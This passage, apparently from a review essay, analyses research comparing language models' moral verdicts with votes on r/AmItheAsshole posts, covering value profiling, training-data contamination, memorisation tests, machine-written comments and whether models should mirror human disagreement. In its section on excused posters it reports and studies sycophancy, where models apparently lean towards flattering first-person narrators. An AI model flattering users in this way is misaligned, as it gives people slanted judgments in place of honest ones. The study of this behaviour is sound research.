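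Russo and colleagues also calculated the normalised entropy of the values mentioned for each dilemma. It averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people, and the difference was larger on divisive dilemmas. If a score of 1 means that all 60 values are equally common, these averages correspond to about 7 and 10 equally common values per dilemma. This difference is much smaller than the top-ten percentages suggest, perhaps partly because people mention different values in different dilemmas, while models repeat the same few.

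It is less clear which values the models neglect. Russo and colleagues report that the largest relative difference is for inclusivity, which people mention 41 percent more often than models do. But values outside the models' top ten make up about 65 percent of people's mentions and 18 percent of the models', so at least one of those values should have a share more than 250 percent larger among people. The 41 percent could be correct if it compares raw counts and the models named many more values in total.

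*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also found a narrow range of reasons, using a different classification. The study gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had another model sort the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 percent of the answers, compared with roughly 20 percent for people. The comparison is only approximate because the human figure is a general norm and doesn't come from people who answered the same dilemmas.

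Models may be able to give more reasons than they normally do. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used a benchmark in which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Three leading models earned 68 to 72 percent of the available marks when they wrote an ordinary analysis. When asked to write such a list themselves, they covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points and added many others. The automated judge may have been lenient, since even a model with 3 billion parameters reached 81 percent. Still, the gain suggests that a prompt like Russo and colleagues', which asks for one verdict and a "concise explanation", brings out only some of the reasons a model could give.

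The question a model is asked also affects which values it mentions. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, models gave more weight to care when they explained what was right or what they would decide than when they predicted what people would do. A model that mostly mentions autonomy and care in its own verdicts might therefore give a wider range of reasons if asked to describe the forum's.

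### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues tried to widen the range of both reasons and verdicts by giving the model a different set of priorities each time they asked about a dilemma. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, has four steps.

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations. These frequencies are called G₀.
2. For each topic t, generate a set of topic frequencies G_t from a Dirichlet distribution centred on G₀: G_t ~ Dirichlet(αG₀), with α = 10. A larger α keeps the topics closer to the overall frequencies.
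3. For a dilemma with N human judgments, draw N value profiles from the frequencies for its topic. Each profile gives some values and their weights.
4. Put one profile in each prompt, tell the model to let it guide the verdict and the explanation, and count the verdicts as before.

For the graduate school story, the model might rate the refusal as unacceptable under a profile that gives most weight to family and loyalty, but acceptable under one that stresses parental responsibility and stability.

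*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) compares the values in models' responses with the profiles the models were meant to follow. For eight values related to personal interests, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two averaged 0.19 without a profile, 0.16 with a full profile and 0.15 with only the most important values. Demographic details barely changed the divergence. The paper's description of its method gives three values per profile as an example, but the published prompt describes a profile of 60, each with an importance from 0 to 1. This difference could affect the results.

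The profiles brought the models' verdicts much closer to the human ones. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

| Dilemmas | Panel of ten models | With value profiles |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,618 | 22 | 8 |
| The most divisive | 31 | 5 |
| 300 that played no part in building the list of values | 24 | 11 |

The explanations also became more varied. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6 to 51.3 percent, and the average normalised entropy rose from 0.46 to 0.52. This is unsurprising, because the prompts specified which values to use. The change in verdicts is more interesting because the profiles contain no verdicts and, as Russo and colleagues point out, a model could have kept its original verdict and used the new values to justify it.

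### Knowledge or mere variety

The 5-point error on the most divisive dilemmas is weak evidence that the profiles help a model understand disagreement. A predictor that always answers 50:50 has the same error on these dilemmas, so anything that makes a model's verdicts vary more would lower its error.

The average over all dilemmas is harder to explain this way. If the error is 5 points in the most divisive of five equal bands and 8 points overall, it must average about 9 points in the other four, where a constant 50:50 answer is off by 30 points. Even the 75:25 rule, which requires knowing which side won, has an overall error of 12.5 points. So with the profiles, the models must have varied their verdicts more on divisive dilemmas than on clear ones. They can't have learned from the profiles which dilemmas were divisive, because all dilemmas on a topic share the same value frequencies.

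But arbitrary profiles might have the same effect. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewriting a post was more likely to change a model's verdict if its answers to the original post varied, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71. An irrelevant list of priorities might likewise change the model's verdict in either direction on close cases but not on clear ones. The variation in its verdicts would then reflect some information about which cases are close, but not how common different values are among people.

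Russo and colleagues' comparison with moral foundations theory is some evidence against the idea that any randomly drawn moral profile will do. The theory divides morality into six broad areas, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Russo and colleagues drew profiles from these areas in the same way, using two methods to estimate how common each one was, and neither improved on the existing results. However, both sides of a family quarrel can appeal to care or fairness, so these profiles may have been too vague to change many verdicts.

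The result also depends heavily on α. The average error was 18.2 points with α at 1, 13.7 at 5, 8.0 at 10, 11.6 at 20 and 14.2 at 50. The error rose again after 10, so more variety was not always better. But a method that only added randomness could also have a best setting, since too little would leave the verdicts uniform and too much would create disagreement in the clear cases. Russo and colleagues had already used 10 in their 2025 preprint, before publishing this comparison, so they probably didn't pick it from these five results.

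α has a surprisingly large effect. The usual way to estimate a topic's frequencies would add 10 imaginary mentions of values, the number set by α, to the real mentions in that topic. With a thousand real mentions, changing α from 5 to 20 would make almost no difference. The published formula has no term for the real mentions, so the researchers may have drawn each topic's frequencies at random around the overall ones. Autonomy, at 5.5 percent overall, would then vary between topics by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The profiles would contain little real information about topics, and the method's success would need another explanation.

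The 5-point error is lower than expected, because even a model that drew its 32 verdicts at random from the recorded human split would miss that split by about 7 points on evenly divided dilemmas. Russo and colleagues may have collected more verdicts for those dilemmas or averaged several runs before comparing. The overall error of 8 points is about what a second group of 32 commenters per dilemma would produce. The 11-point error on the unseen dilemmas is a safer estimate of how well the method works, and it is still less than half the panel's error.

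To separate knowledge from variety, researchers need a control in which the profiles are equally varied but wrong. They could give each dilemma profiles from another topic, or keep the weights and assign them to randomly chosen values. If the error stayed near 8 points, the content of the profiles would not matter. *C-VARC* (2025), a collection of Chinese moral rules, includes a similar control for training. The researchers trained a model on rules paired with the values they express, then repeated the training with the pairs shuffled, keeping each of the 50 values as common as before. Shuffling made the model substantially worse on two tests of values.

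*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) summarises individual raters' values in ordinary language and finds that these summaries contain more information about the raters' answers than demographics do. Each of those profiles describes a real person, whereas Dynamic Moral Profiling draws values from a pool, so its profiles may contain combinations of values that few real people have.

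### The same label for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models choose their reasons from the same list, which avoided having to extract values from free text. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five areas, and had three people from a pool of five judge each item. Seven models followed the same instructions. For the commonsense items, people and models that judged an action wrong also chose one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect.

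The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, agreed with the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of items. Machidon and colleagues compared the principles using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles that two judges both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one judge chose harm and promise-keeping while the other chose harm and respect, they would share one of three principles, for an overlap of 0.33.

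| Pairs compared | Overlap on commonsense items | Overlap on items about duties |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Two leading models | 0.69 | 0.48 |

People's reasons differed from each other almost as much as they differed from the models' reasons, so most of the low overlap between people and models reflects ordinary human variety. The person-to-model figures also include four weaker open models. The leading models, shown in the last row, chose much more similar principles to one another, which fits the earlier finding that they tend to make the same recommendations.

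Some differences between the reasons people and models chose were systematic. In one item about duties, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected this excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9 percent), and the leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57.0 percent). The models' answers seem to reflect the theft itself, while most of the people considered whether the theft affected the duty to pay.

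Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models have a narrower moral vocabulary than people, but some of their results don't support this. On the commonsense items, harm, the most common principle, made up 41.3 percent of people's choices and only 34.7 percent of the leading models'. The main difference on these items was that the models chose respect more often, and truthfulness and promise-keeping less often. The study used a fixed list of ten principles and five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, so it supports the claim that models weigh reasons differently more strongly than the claim that they use fewer reasons.

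### Stated reasons and actual causes

None of these comparisons shows why a model reached its verdict. Russo and colleagues' prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so when a model answers immediately, its explanation can't have influenced its verdict. Models such as o1 reason before they answer, but the researchers analysed only the final explanations. Asking for the explanation first doesn't guarantee that it is accurate either. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models wrote plausible step-by-step reasoning that omitted what had determined their answers. In their own tests, a few models appealed to universal principles but chose actions that fitted a lower stage of Kohlberg's scheme.

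Models' explanations are sometimes accurate. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) examines models' reasoning when a prompt contains information meant to sway a moral choice. In most cases, the reasoning included a statement that this information had shaped the decision. People's explanations can also be misleading, since a forum comment is partly an attempt to persuade other readers and may leave out what moved its writer.

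Researchers can test whether a stated reason affects a verdict by changing the story. Suppose a model condemns the sister in the airport story and gives her broken promise as the reason. In a second version, she never promised her brother a lift. If the model condemns her just as often, its verdict probably didn't depend on the promise. Readers who cared about the promise should change their verdicts, which should shift the human split, and a model that matched the first split for the wrong reasons would probably fail to match the second.

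## How public forum text in training data can distort the scores

Data contamination (test material in a model's training data) raises scores on most benchmarks. When the model has to predict what share of people chose each verdict, contamination can also lower scores, because a model that has memorised the most popular verdict may give too little probability to the others.

### What a model may have memorised

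The votes are in the comments, so a story alone reveals little about them unless the poster edited it after reading the replies. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, mentions test sets that shared text, but not answers, with the training data.

The official verdict reveals more, but it can mislead a model about how commenters were split. In the airport story, five of eight commenters said NTA (the poster is not at fault). The table shows what would happen on this story if a model relied entirely on what it had memorised.

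| What the model reproduces | Its share for NTA | Majority correct? | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a 50:50 guess) | 50% | Tie | 0.125 |
| The official verdict, NTA | 100% | Yes | 0.375 |
| Three top comments, all NTA | 100% | Yes | 0.375 |
| Three top comments, two NTA and one YTA | 67% | Yes | 0.04 |
| All eight verdicts | 62.5% | Yes | 0 |

If the official verdict always matched the majority, a model that repeated official verdicts would have perfect majority accuracy and an average error of 0.25 across the Moral Dilemma Dataset. Memorised verdicts would therefore pull every model's error towards 0.25. If a model had memorised the verdicts for a typical fifth of the dilemmas, an error of 0.34 would improve to about 0.32, but an error of 0.10 would worsen to 0.13.

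The distortion is greater when the official verdict differs from the majority. In the earlier example, one YTA comment with 900 upvotes outranked ten NTA comments. If the bot follows the top comment, a model that had memorised the bot's verdict would answer YTA and miss the commenters' split by 91 percentage points.

Memorised comments improve a model's match with human disagreement only if they include comments from the minority. The model is probably more likely to have seen the most upvoted comments, since people who copy a thread elsewhere have little reason to copy the rest. Remembering only those comments could then have the same effect as remembering the thread's official verdict.

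A file of vote counts is the most complete leak. Lourie and colleagues released the Scruples anecdotes and their judgments publicly, and a model that had memorised the file could state every split exactly. The same model might still answer NTA every time it was asked for its own verdict, since models often fail to sample from percentages they can state. The leak would inflate the score for stated percentages without changing the score for repeated sampling.

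A model can also learn the forum's habits without memorising any particular thread. On Scruples, a predictor that ignores the story and always gives the forum's overall share of each verdict closes about 55 percent of the gap between the cross-entropy of a uniform guess and the best achievable. Using these overall shares is legitimate if researchers claim only that a model can predict the forum, but it inflates the score if they claim that the model understands moral disagreement in general.

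Contamination could also make a model's answers less varied. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detection method by Dong and colleagues (2024) that assumes a model answers test material more consistently after training on it. But contamination is probably not the main reason models' verdicts vary so little. The requests and human ratings in Taubenfeld and colleagues' benchmark were new, so the models could hardly have memorised the votes, yet their answers were still nearly uniform.

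### How threads reach training data

Archives are the simplest route for forum text to enter training data. Pushshift, the archive that Lourie and colleagues used, contains comments as well as posts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used its data to study 51 Reddit forums up to December 2024. Reddit restricted access to its data interface in April 2023, but copies of the archive still circulate, and developers can use them. For their debate study, Sachdeva and van Nuenen got post identifiers from AcademicTorrents, a site for sharing large research files, and then downloaded the threads from Reddit.

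In 2022, Reddit reported that r/AmItheAsshole was its most-viewed community. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* notes that users continue to discuss stories outside their original threads, in forums such as r/BestofRedditorUpdates. Copies of a story make a model more likely to memorise it, so the most famous stories are the riskiest to use as test items.

Some developers pay for access to forum text. In a lawsuit against Anthropic, Reddit says it has licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI but not with Anthropic, and alleges that Anthropic's bots copied its content without permission to train Claude (*Terms of Service Just Got Teeth*, National Law Review, 2026). *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to a California state court in March 2026. In September, a San Francisco judge largely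 rejected Anthropic's attempt to dismiss it (Berg, *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*, 2026). The court has not decided whether Anthropic is liable.

Forum text can also reach AI developers through intermediaries. In a separate case, Reddit accuses SerpApi of scraping its content to sell to Perplexity for training AI models. A federal judge in Manhattan allowed most of the case to proceed in July 2026 (Weld, 2026, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*).

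We can't tell from a licence or a lawsuit whether a particular thread is in a particular model's training data, or whether the developer kept the comments. But forum text can reach training data by so many routes that researchers can't assume an old thread is absent.

### Using posts that are newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a thread that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. Three collections of forum posts rely on this to avoid memorised threads, so the table compares their dates with the models' training cutoffs (the dates of the newest text used in the main stage of training). The cutoffs come from the developers' own documentation.

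| Dates of the posts | Examples of models with earlier cutoffs | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to March 2023 | GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 (September 2021) | Claude Haiku (August 2023 or later), Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B (no published cutoff) |
| July to December 2024 | GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini (October 2023), Llama 3 70B (December 2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April 2024) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (July 2024) |
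| January to March 2025 | GPT-4.1 (June 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (November 2024) | None obvious |

The protection against overlap with training data is weakest for the oldest collection. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the most recent posts available and used model versions whose training data did not overlap with them, but they acknowledge that some developers had not published the information needed to confirm this. The first Claude Haiku model has a cutoff about five months after the last post, so its training data may have included some of the posts. If so, this gave it no obvious advantage, since GPT-4's verdicts matched the forum's official ones more closely.

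The second collection is the Moral Dilemma Dataset. In their preprint, Russo and colleagues noted that its posts came after the GPT models' cutoff "at the time of the experiment". Most of the other models they tested also have cutoffs before the posts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku overlaps with them by a month at most. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* and the debate study used posts from the first three months of 2025. These dates protect both studies fairly well, although the former claims only that they reduce overlap with many documented training sets.

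A model may have seen threads posted after its training cutoff, because developers may use newer text in later stages of training. Llama 2's main training data ends in September 2022, for example, but Meta used data from as late as July 2023 in later stages. A model with web search could also look up the thread during the test, so researchers need to turn that feature off. Even if a model has never seen the test threads, it can still use what it learned about the forum's habits from older ones.

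The protection is also temporary, because by the end of 2026 all three collections are old enough to be in a new model's training data, along with any copies of the stories. If a model released in 2026 had an error of 0.15 on the Moral Dilemma Dataset, compared with 0.25 for GPT-4o mini, we couldn't tell from those two scores how much of the improvement came from better prediction. Researchers' data releases add to the problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* describes a plan to publish its dilemmas together with information about the comments.

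Researchers can restore the protection by collecting new posts, which the Scruples code was designed to support. They then have to test the older models on the new posts too, because later posts may be easier or harder to predict.

### Rewriting the posts

As a second precaution, Russo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rewrite each post as a neutral story without the forum's language. They then used the same model to check three times whether the story still resembled material from r/AmItheAsshole, and kept only the 7.2 percent of posts whose rewrites were never flagged.

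This filter tests whether the model recognises a genre, not whether it remembers a particular story. GPT-4o mini could hardly have remembered the posts, because they were at least eight months newer than its cutoff, yet it flagged 92.8 percent of the rewritten versions at least once. It must have been responding to their subject or style, so the filter provides little information about which stories a model has memorised.

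Chance may also have decided which stories passed. If every rewritten story had a 58 percent chance of a yes each time the researchers asked, about 7 percent would get three noes. At the other extreme, the model might always give the same answer about the same story, and the 7.2 percent that passed would be the stories least typical of the forum. Russo and colleagues don't report how often the three answers agreed, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

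If the filter did select unusual stories, results for them may not apply to ordinary ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* notes the same problem with its attempt to measure contamination. Its researchers compared scores on whole test sets with scores on only the "clean" items, but they couldn't be sure the clean items were as difficult as the full sets. An easier clean subset could hide the effect of memorisation.

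The rewriting might not stop a model from recognising a story it had seen. One published example keeps the ages of two sisters, their jobs at the same restaurant, a missed rule about senior-discount drinks and the two dollars left in a till. These details are probably enough to identify the original thread.

The same example shows that rewriting can also cause errors unrelated to memory. A 16-year-old cashier breaks a store rule, and her 20-year-old sister, who is her supervisor, files a disciplinary report. The retelling is in the third person and doesn't reveal which sister wrote the post. Russo and colleagues ask the model whether "the main actor's behavior" is acceptable, but the commenters judged the poster. Suppose the supervisor wrote the post and 80 percent of commenters blamed her. If a model also blamed her but took the cashier to be the main actor, it might answer "acceptable"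 every time. Its recorded error would be 0.80, even though it agreed with most commenters.

Russo and colleagues checked whether the retellings kept the meaning of the posts. They recruited 100 people, presented half the material in its original form and half rewritten, and asked multiple-choice questions about who the narrator was, what kind of issue was involved, how many parties there were and which action was in dispute. Between 86 and 92 percent of the answers about the rewritten versions matched the most common answer about the originals. This suggests that the retellings preserved the plots, but the participants weren't asked for moral verdicts. The models' verdicts on the retellings are still compared with human votes on the original posts.

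That difference matters because *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that a change of viewpoint alone can overturn about a quarter of a model's verdicts. People might also judge a neutral summary differently from a personal plea. Researchers could test this by having one group of new readers vote on the originals and another on the retellings. If the two groups' votes split differently, part of the models' apparent error would come from the rewriting.

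GPT-4o mini was also one of the ten models tested, so it judged stories it had written. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit its posts and excluded that model from its test because a model may respond to familiar features of its own style. OpenAI's three models came closest to the human votes on the Moral Dilemma Dataset. It is unknown whether they benefited from judging text written by an OpenAI model, but testing them on retellings by another developer's model would show whether they did.

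### Why models matched the votes for excused posters better

Rewriting the posts nearly eliminated the imbalance described earlier. On the original posts, the models' Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human verdicts was 0.12 when nearly everyone supported the poster and over 0.35 when nearly everyone opposed the poster.

To get a sense of the size of this gap, suppose that 95 percent of people take one side. With natural logarithms, a model that took the same side 77 percent of the time would have a divergence of about 0.12, and one that did so 59 percent of the time would have a divergence of about 0.35. (Other errors can produce the same figures, since overconfidence also increases the divergence.)

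Memory of particular threads does not explain the imbalance well. A model that had memorized the verdicts should match nearly unanimous votes equally well whether they went against the poster or in the poster's favor. The posts were also too recent for most of the models to have seen.

Russo and colleagues' own explanation, sycophancy, fits the evidence better. The original posts come from people who hope to hear that they were in the right. When a post is retold in the third person, the model is no longer answering someone it might flatter.

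But a habit learned from the forum would produce the same pattern. NTA is by far the forum's most common verdict, and a model that leaned towards it regardless of the story would do well when commenters excused the poster and badly when they didn't. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* reports that GPT-4.1 gave NTA an average probability of 87 percent on forum posts without distracting text. Rewriting removes both the forum's jargon and the narrator's voice, so it might eliminate either cause. Researchers could separate the two by removing the jargon but keeping the first-person narration. If the imbalance persisted, flattery would be the better explanation.

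*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the narrator's voice more directly, using 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster. The researchers gave each model the same situation once in the poster's own voice and once as a neutral third-person account, then had another model compare the blame in the two replies. A pair scored 1 if the model blamed the poster more in the third-person version, 0 if it blamed the poster less, and 0.5 if the blame was equal. An average above 0.5 means that the model blames people less when they tell their own story.

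GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no such favoritism. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, averaged 0.56. The result partly depends on the prompt. When Isley and colleagues told Claude and Gemini to acknowledge the other person's perspective more, their averages rose to 0.56 and 0.54.

These newer models were still lenient compared with the top comments. Of the 1,892 posts with a usable top comment, the three models blamed the poster in 46 to 52 percent, and Llama 4 Scout did so in about 18 percent. A model can therefore be lenient without favoring the narrator. Some of this leniency may be reasonable disagreement with a harsh comment. In a related experiment, even on posts where both the top comment and a model's reply had blamed the poster, participants disagreed 27 percent of the time.

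The same figures are evidence against a simple form of contamination, in which models repeat memorised top comments. The posts are probably old enough to be in the training data of models from 2026, and every top comment blamed the poster, so a model that repeated those comments would have blamed nearly every poster. The models may have memorised some of the comments without using them, but memorised comments clearly didn't determine most of their verdicts.

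### Testing for memory directly

Dates and rewriting are indirect defences. Researchers can also use several methods to test whether a model has memorised particular material.

In a completion test, researchers give the model the beginning of a text, have it choose the most likely token at each step, and check whether it reproduces the rest. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviews evidence that a model needs repeated exposure to a text to reproduce it, and that larger models and longer openings make success more likely. A failed completion is therefore weak evidence that the model never saw the text. A successful completion can also mislead, and *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), which examines false positives and false negatives in such tests, cites work by Liu and colleagues (2025) on models that complete texts they were not explicitly trained on.

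A quiz is less demanding because the model only has to recognise the original text among versions with a few words changed. It also works with models whose probabilities are hidden. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) used a quiz on a dataset of user-generated text containing queer slang. The estimated contamination was 57 to 62 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 to 17 percent for Llama 4 Scout, 11 to 15 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, and 0 percent for Qwen3-32B. If models differ this much on forum posts, contamination could change their ranking on a moral benchmark.

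Another approach, membership inference, uses the model's probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training data. A common measure is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i),

where n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to token i before seeing it. Low perplexity means that the model found the text predictable. A text full of clichés is predictable too, so *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) compares the test material with texts the model has probably memorised and with texts it can't have seen. For a forum benchmark, famous old threads could serve as the first group and posts from after the cutoff as the second. But language and topics change over time, and the test might detect the age of a post rather than its presence in the training data.

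All these tests were designed to detect text, and a model that was trained on a story may not have been trained on its votes. To test for memorised votes, researchers would have to prompt the model for the counts. The gym anecdote in Scruples, for example, received nine votes, and there are 715 ways to divide nine votes among the five verdicts. A model that gave the exact counts for many such anecdotes would almost certainly have been trained on the file. Oren and colleagues (2023) proposed another test for released files, which checks whether a model assigns the items a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. A model that was not trained on the file should favour neither order.

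Researchers can also compare scores on old and new posts. Since the forum may have changed, the comparison needs two models, only one of which could have been trained on the old posts. The error figures below are invented.

| | Posts from 2022 | Posts from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, which could have seen neither set | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Newer model, which could have seen only the 2022 posts | 0.18 | 0.24 |
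| Newer model's advantage | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The newer model is only 0.01 better on posts that neither model could have seen. The other 0.05 of its advantage on the old posts is probably due to contamination, though the newer model might be better at the kinds of stories people posted in 2022. The researchers should compare majority accuracy the same way. If the newer model had mainly memorised official verdicts, its accuracy would improve on the old posts while its match to the split might get worse.

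No one seems to have published results from any of these tests on Scruples, the Moral Dilemma Dataset or the other two collections of posts. Russo and colleagues report no direct test of memorisation, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen rely on dates. The best available evidence is indirect. At temperature 0, a model that had memorised the majority verdict on every dilemma in the Moral Dilemma Dataset would have an error of 0.25, but the ten models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.41. The models therefore can't have been repeating memorised majority verdicts for every dilemma, though they may have memorised some threads.

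### Machine-written posts and comments

Language models can also contaminate the human data, because people can use them to write posts and comments that benchmarks then count as human. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of Reddit's moderators, already noted that neither people nor software could reliably identify such text.

La Cava and colleagues made the first large-scale study of machine-written text on Reddit. It covered 51 forums from January 2022 to December 2024, including r/AITAH, which is similar to r/AmItheAsshole. They used a program that measures how closely a text's word choices follow the statistical patterns of a language model. To avoid false alarms, they examined only texts of at least 250 tokens and counted only those the program rated at least 99 percent likely to be machine-written.

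By this strict standard, machine-written text was rare overall but reached 8 or 9 percent of comments in some forums in some months. Lowering the threshold to 95 percent doubled the estimate. La Cava and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, which classified about 2.5 percent of 982,000 Reddit posts as machine-written. None of these figures is specific to r/AmItheAsshole, and the minimum length would exclude many of its comments, which can be as short as a verdict and a sentence.

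Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran detectors of machine-written text on 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. The share of machine-written posts rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more in forums where people seek information than in hobby forums. This comparison cancels out the detectors' mistakes on human writing, but it measures only the difference between the two kinds of forum, not the total amount of machine-written text. It also covers only the months around ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it is weak evidence about votes cast in 2025 or 2026.

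Forum votes are misleading when a language model chooses the verdict, whether a person or a bot posts it. But someone may decide that the poster is at fault and only ask a chatbot to put the reasons into better English. That vote is still human, even though a machine wrote the comment. Votes on an invented story are also human if real people cast them.

We can estimate how much this would matter. If a fraction a of the votes come from models that say NTA with probability r, and a share h of people say NTA, the recorded share is

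(1 − a)h + ar.

Suppose 40 percent of people excuse the poster and models do so 87 percent of the time, which is the average probability that GPT-4.1 gave to NTA. If models cast 2.5 percent of the votes, the recorded share excusing the poster would rise to about 41 percent. If they cast 9 percent, it would rise to about 44 percent.

An error of this size can't explain a 25-point gap between models and people, but it would matter for more accurate methods such as Dynamic Moral Profiling, which has a reported error of 8 points. Unlike chance errors, it wouldn't shrink with more votes. It would also make models look closer to people than they are, because some of the responses counted as human would come from models.

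Machine-written comments can distort official verdicts more easily than comment counts, since a single popular comment can decide a verdict. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of machine-written and human comments in 102 combinations of forum and month. They found a consistent difference in 26, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of those. Ten of the 26 came from r/relationship_advice. If machine-written comments also score higher on r/AmItheAsshole, a few of them could decide a disproportionate number of official verdicts.

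Removing suspicious comments with a detector would create other errors. Suppose 2.5 percent of comments are machine-written, and a detector catches 80 percent of them but also flags 1.5 percent of the human ones. About 42 percent of the comments it removed would then be human. Some groups might also lose more votes than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran a freely available detector on 59,947 Reddit posts, and it flagged 1.9 percent of those by people who were probably autistic, compared with 1.5 percent of the rest. The difference is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written.

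The two kinds of contamination make it hard to choose a date range. Scruples, with posts from 2018 and 2019, should contain almost no machine-written votes, but it is very likely to be in the training data of new models. Posts from 2026 are less likely to have been memorised but more likely to have machine-written comments. To avoid both problems, researchers could write new stories, collect verdicts from readers under supervision, and keep the votes private until they have finished testing the models.

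## Whether a model should reproduce moral disagreement

A model could match the human split perfectly, on stories it had never seen, and we would still have to decide whether an assistant ought to answer that way. The argument that it should has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasonable people disagree about some moral questions.
2. A system that advises millions of people should not narrow the range of views they hold.
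3. So when people disagree about a moral question, the system should give each answer as often as people do.

Studies rarely state the argument in full, but Russo and colleagues rely on something close to it. They treat moral advice as matching the distribution of human judgments, and they worry that models overlook minority opinions in the ambiguous cases where people are most likely to want guidance.

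### Which disagreements are reasonable

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, follow the political philosopher John Rawls in holding that many moral cases allow several reasonable responses. They think this is true of most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. But a divided vote doesn't prove that both sides are reasonable. For example, some of the three people who blamed the sister in the airport story may have skipped the part about her brother's behavior at dinner.

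*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. By the second criterion, a widespread prejudice could count as reasonable. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of hostility towards Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. If 60 percent of a population held such a view, a model that matched the population would express it in 60 percent of its answers, and a model that never expressed it would have an error of 0.60.

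Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model matched to a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. They suggest limiting the model to a set of reasonable answers, and their definition allows extra restrictions, such as safety rules. Someone then has to decide which answers to exclude, and vote counts aren't enough to decide this or to show that an unpopular view is mistaken. A model matched to public opinion in a society that accepted slavery would have defended slavery in most of its answers.

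Forum threads raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because a model that perfectly matched the commenters would also reproduce their biases and mistakes. If 95 percent of commenters agreed on a verdict, the model would give the opposite verdict to one user in 20, even if the dissenting commenters had misread the story.

### How advice could narrow the range of views

Assistants may make people's opinions more uniform. Sorensen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models influenced their users' judgments. Taubenfeld and colleagues argue that a model with millions of users pushes all of them in the same direction if it always takes the same side on a divisive question. They also found that models from different developers usually recommend the same action, which suggests that users can't easily avoid this by switching assistants.

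Still, a narrower range of views isn't always a loss. Far fewer people defend slavery today than two centuries ago, and nobody should want an assistant to restore the earlier range. Talat and colleagues argue that societies form and revise their ethical views through debate and dissent. On that account, it matters whether people change their minds because they heard a good argument or because every assistant repeats the same verdict, since only the first group has taken part in the debate. If this is the main concern, assistants should help users weigh the reasons on each side, and the proportion of users who receive each verdict matters less.

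### Verdicts handed out by lot

Suppose a million people each ask an assistant about a case like the airport story, in which 62.5 percent of people excuse the sister. An assistant that always gives the majority verdict tells all of them that she did nothing wrong. An assistant that picks verdicts at random to match the human split tells 375,000 of them that she was at fault. Those 375,000 people see only one verdict and don't know that it was picked at random or that most people would disagree with it.

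If the sister and her brother both asked, they would receive different verdicts about 47 percent of the time (2 × 0.625 × 0.375). An assistant that matches the population's split would also agree with individual users less often than one that always gives the majority verdict. A randomly drawn verdict matches a randomly chosen person's view 53 percent of the time (0.625² + 0.375²), while the majority verdict matches it 62.5 percent of the time.

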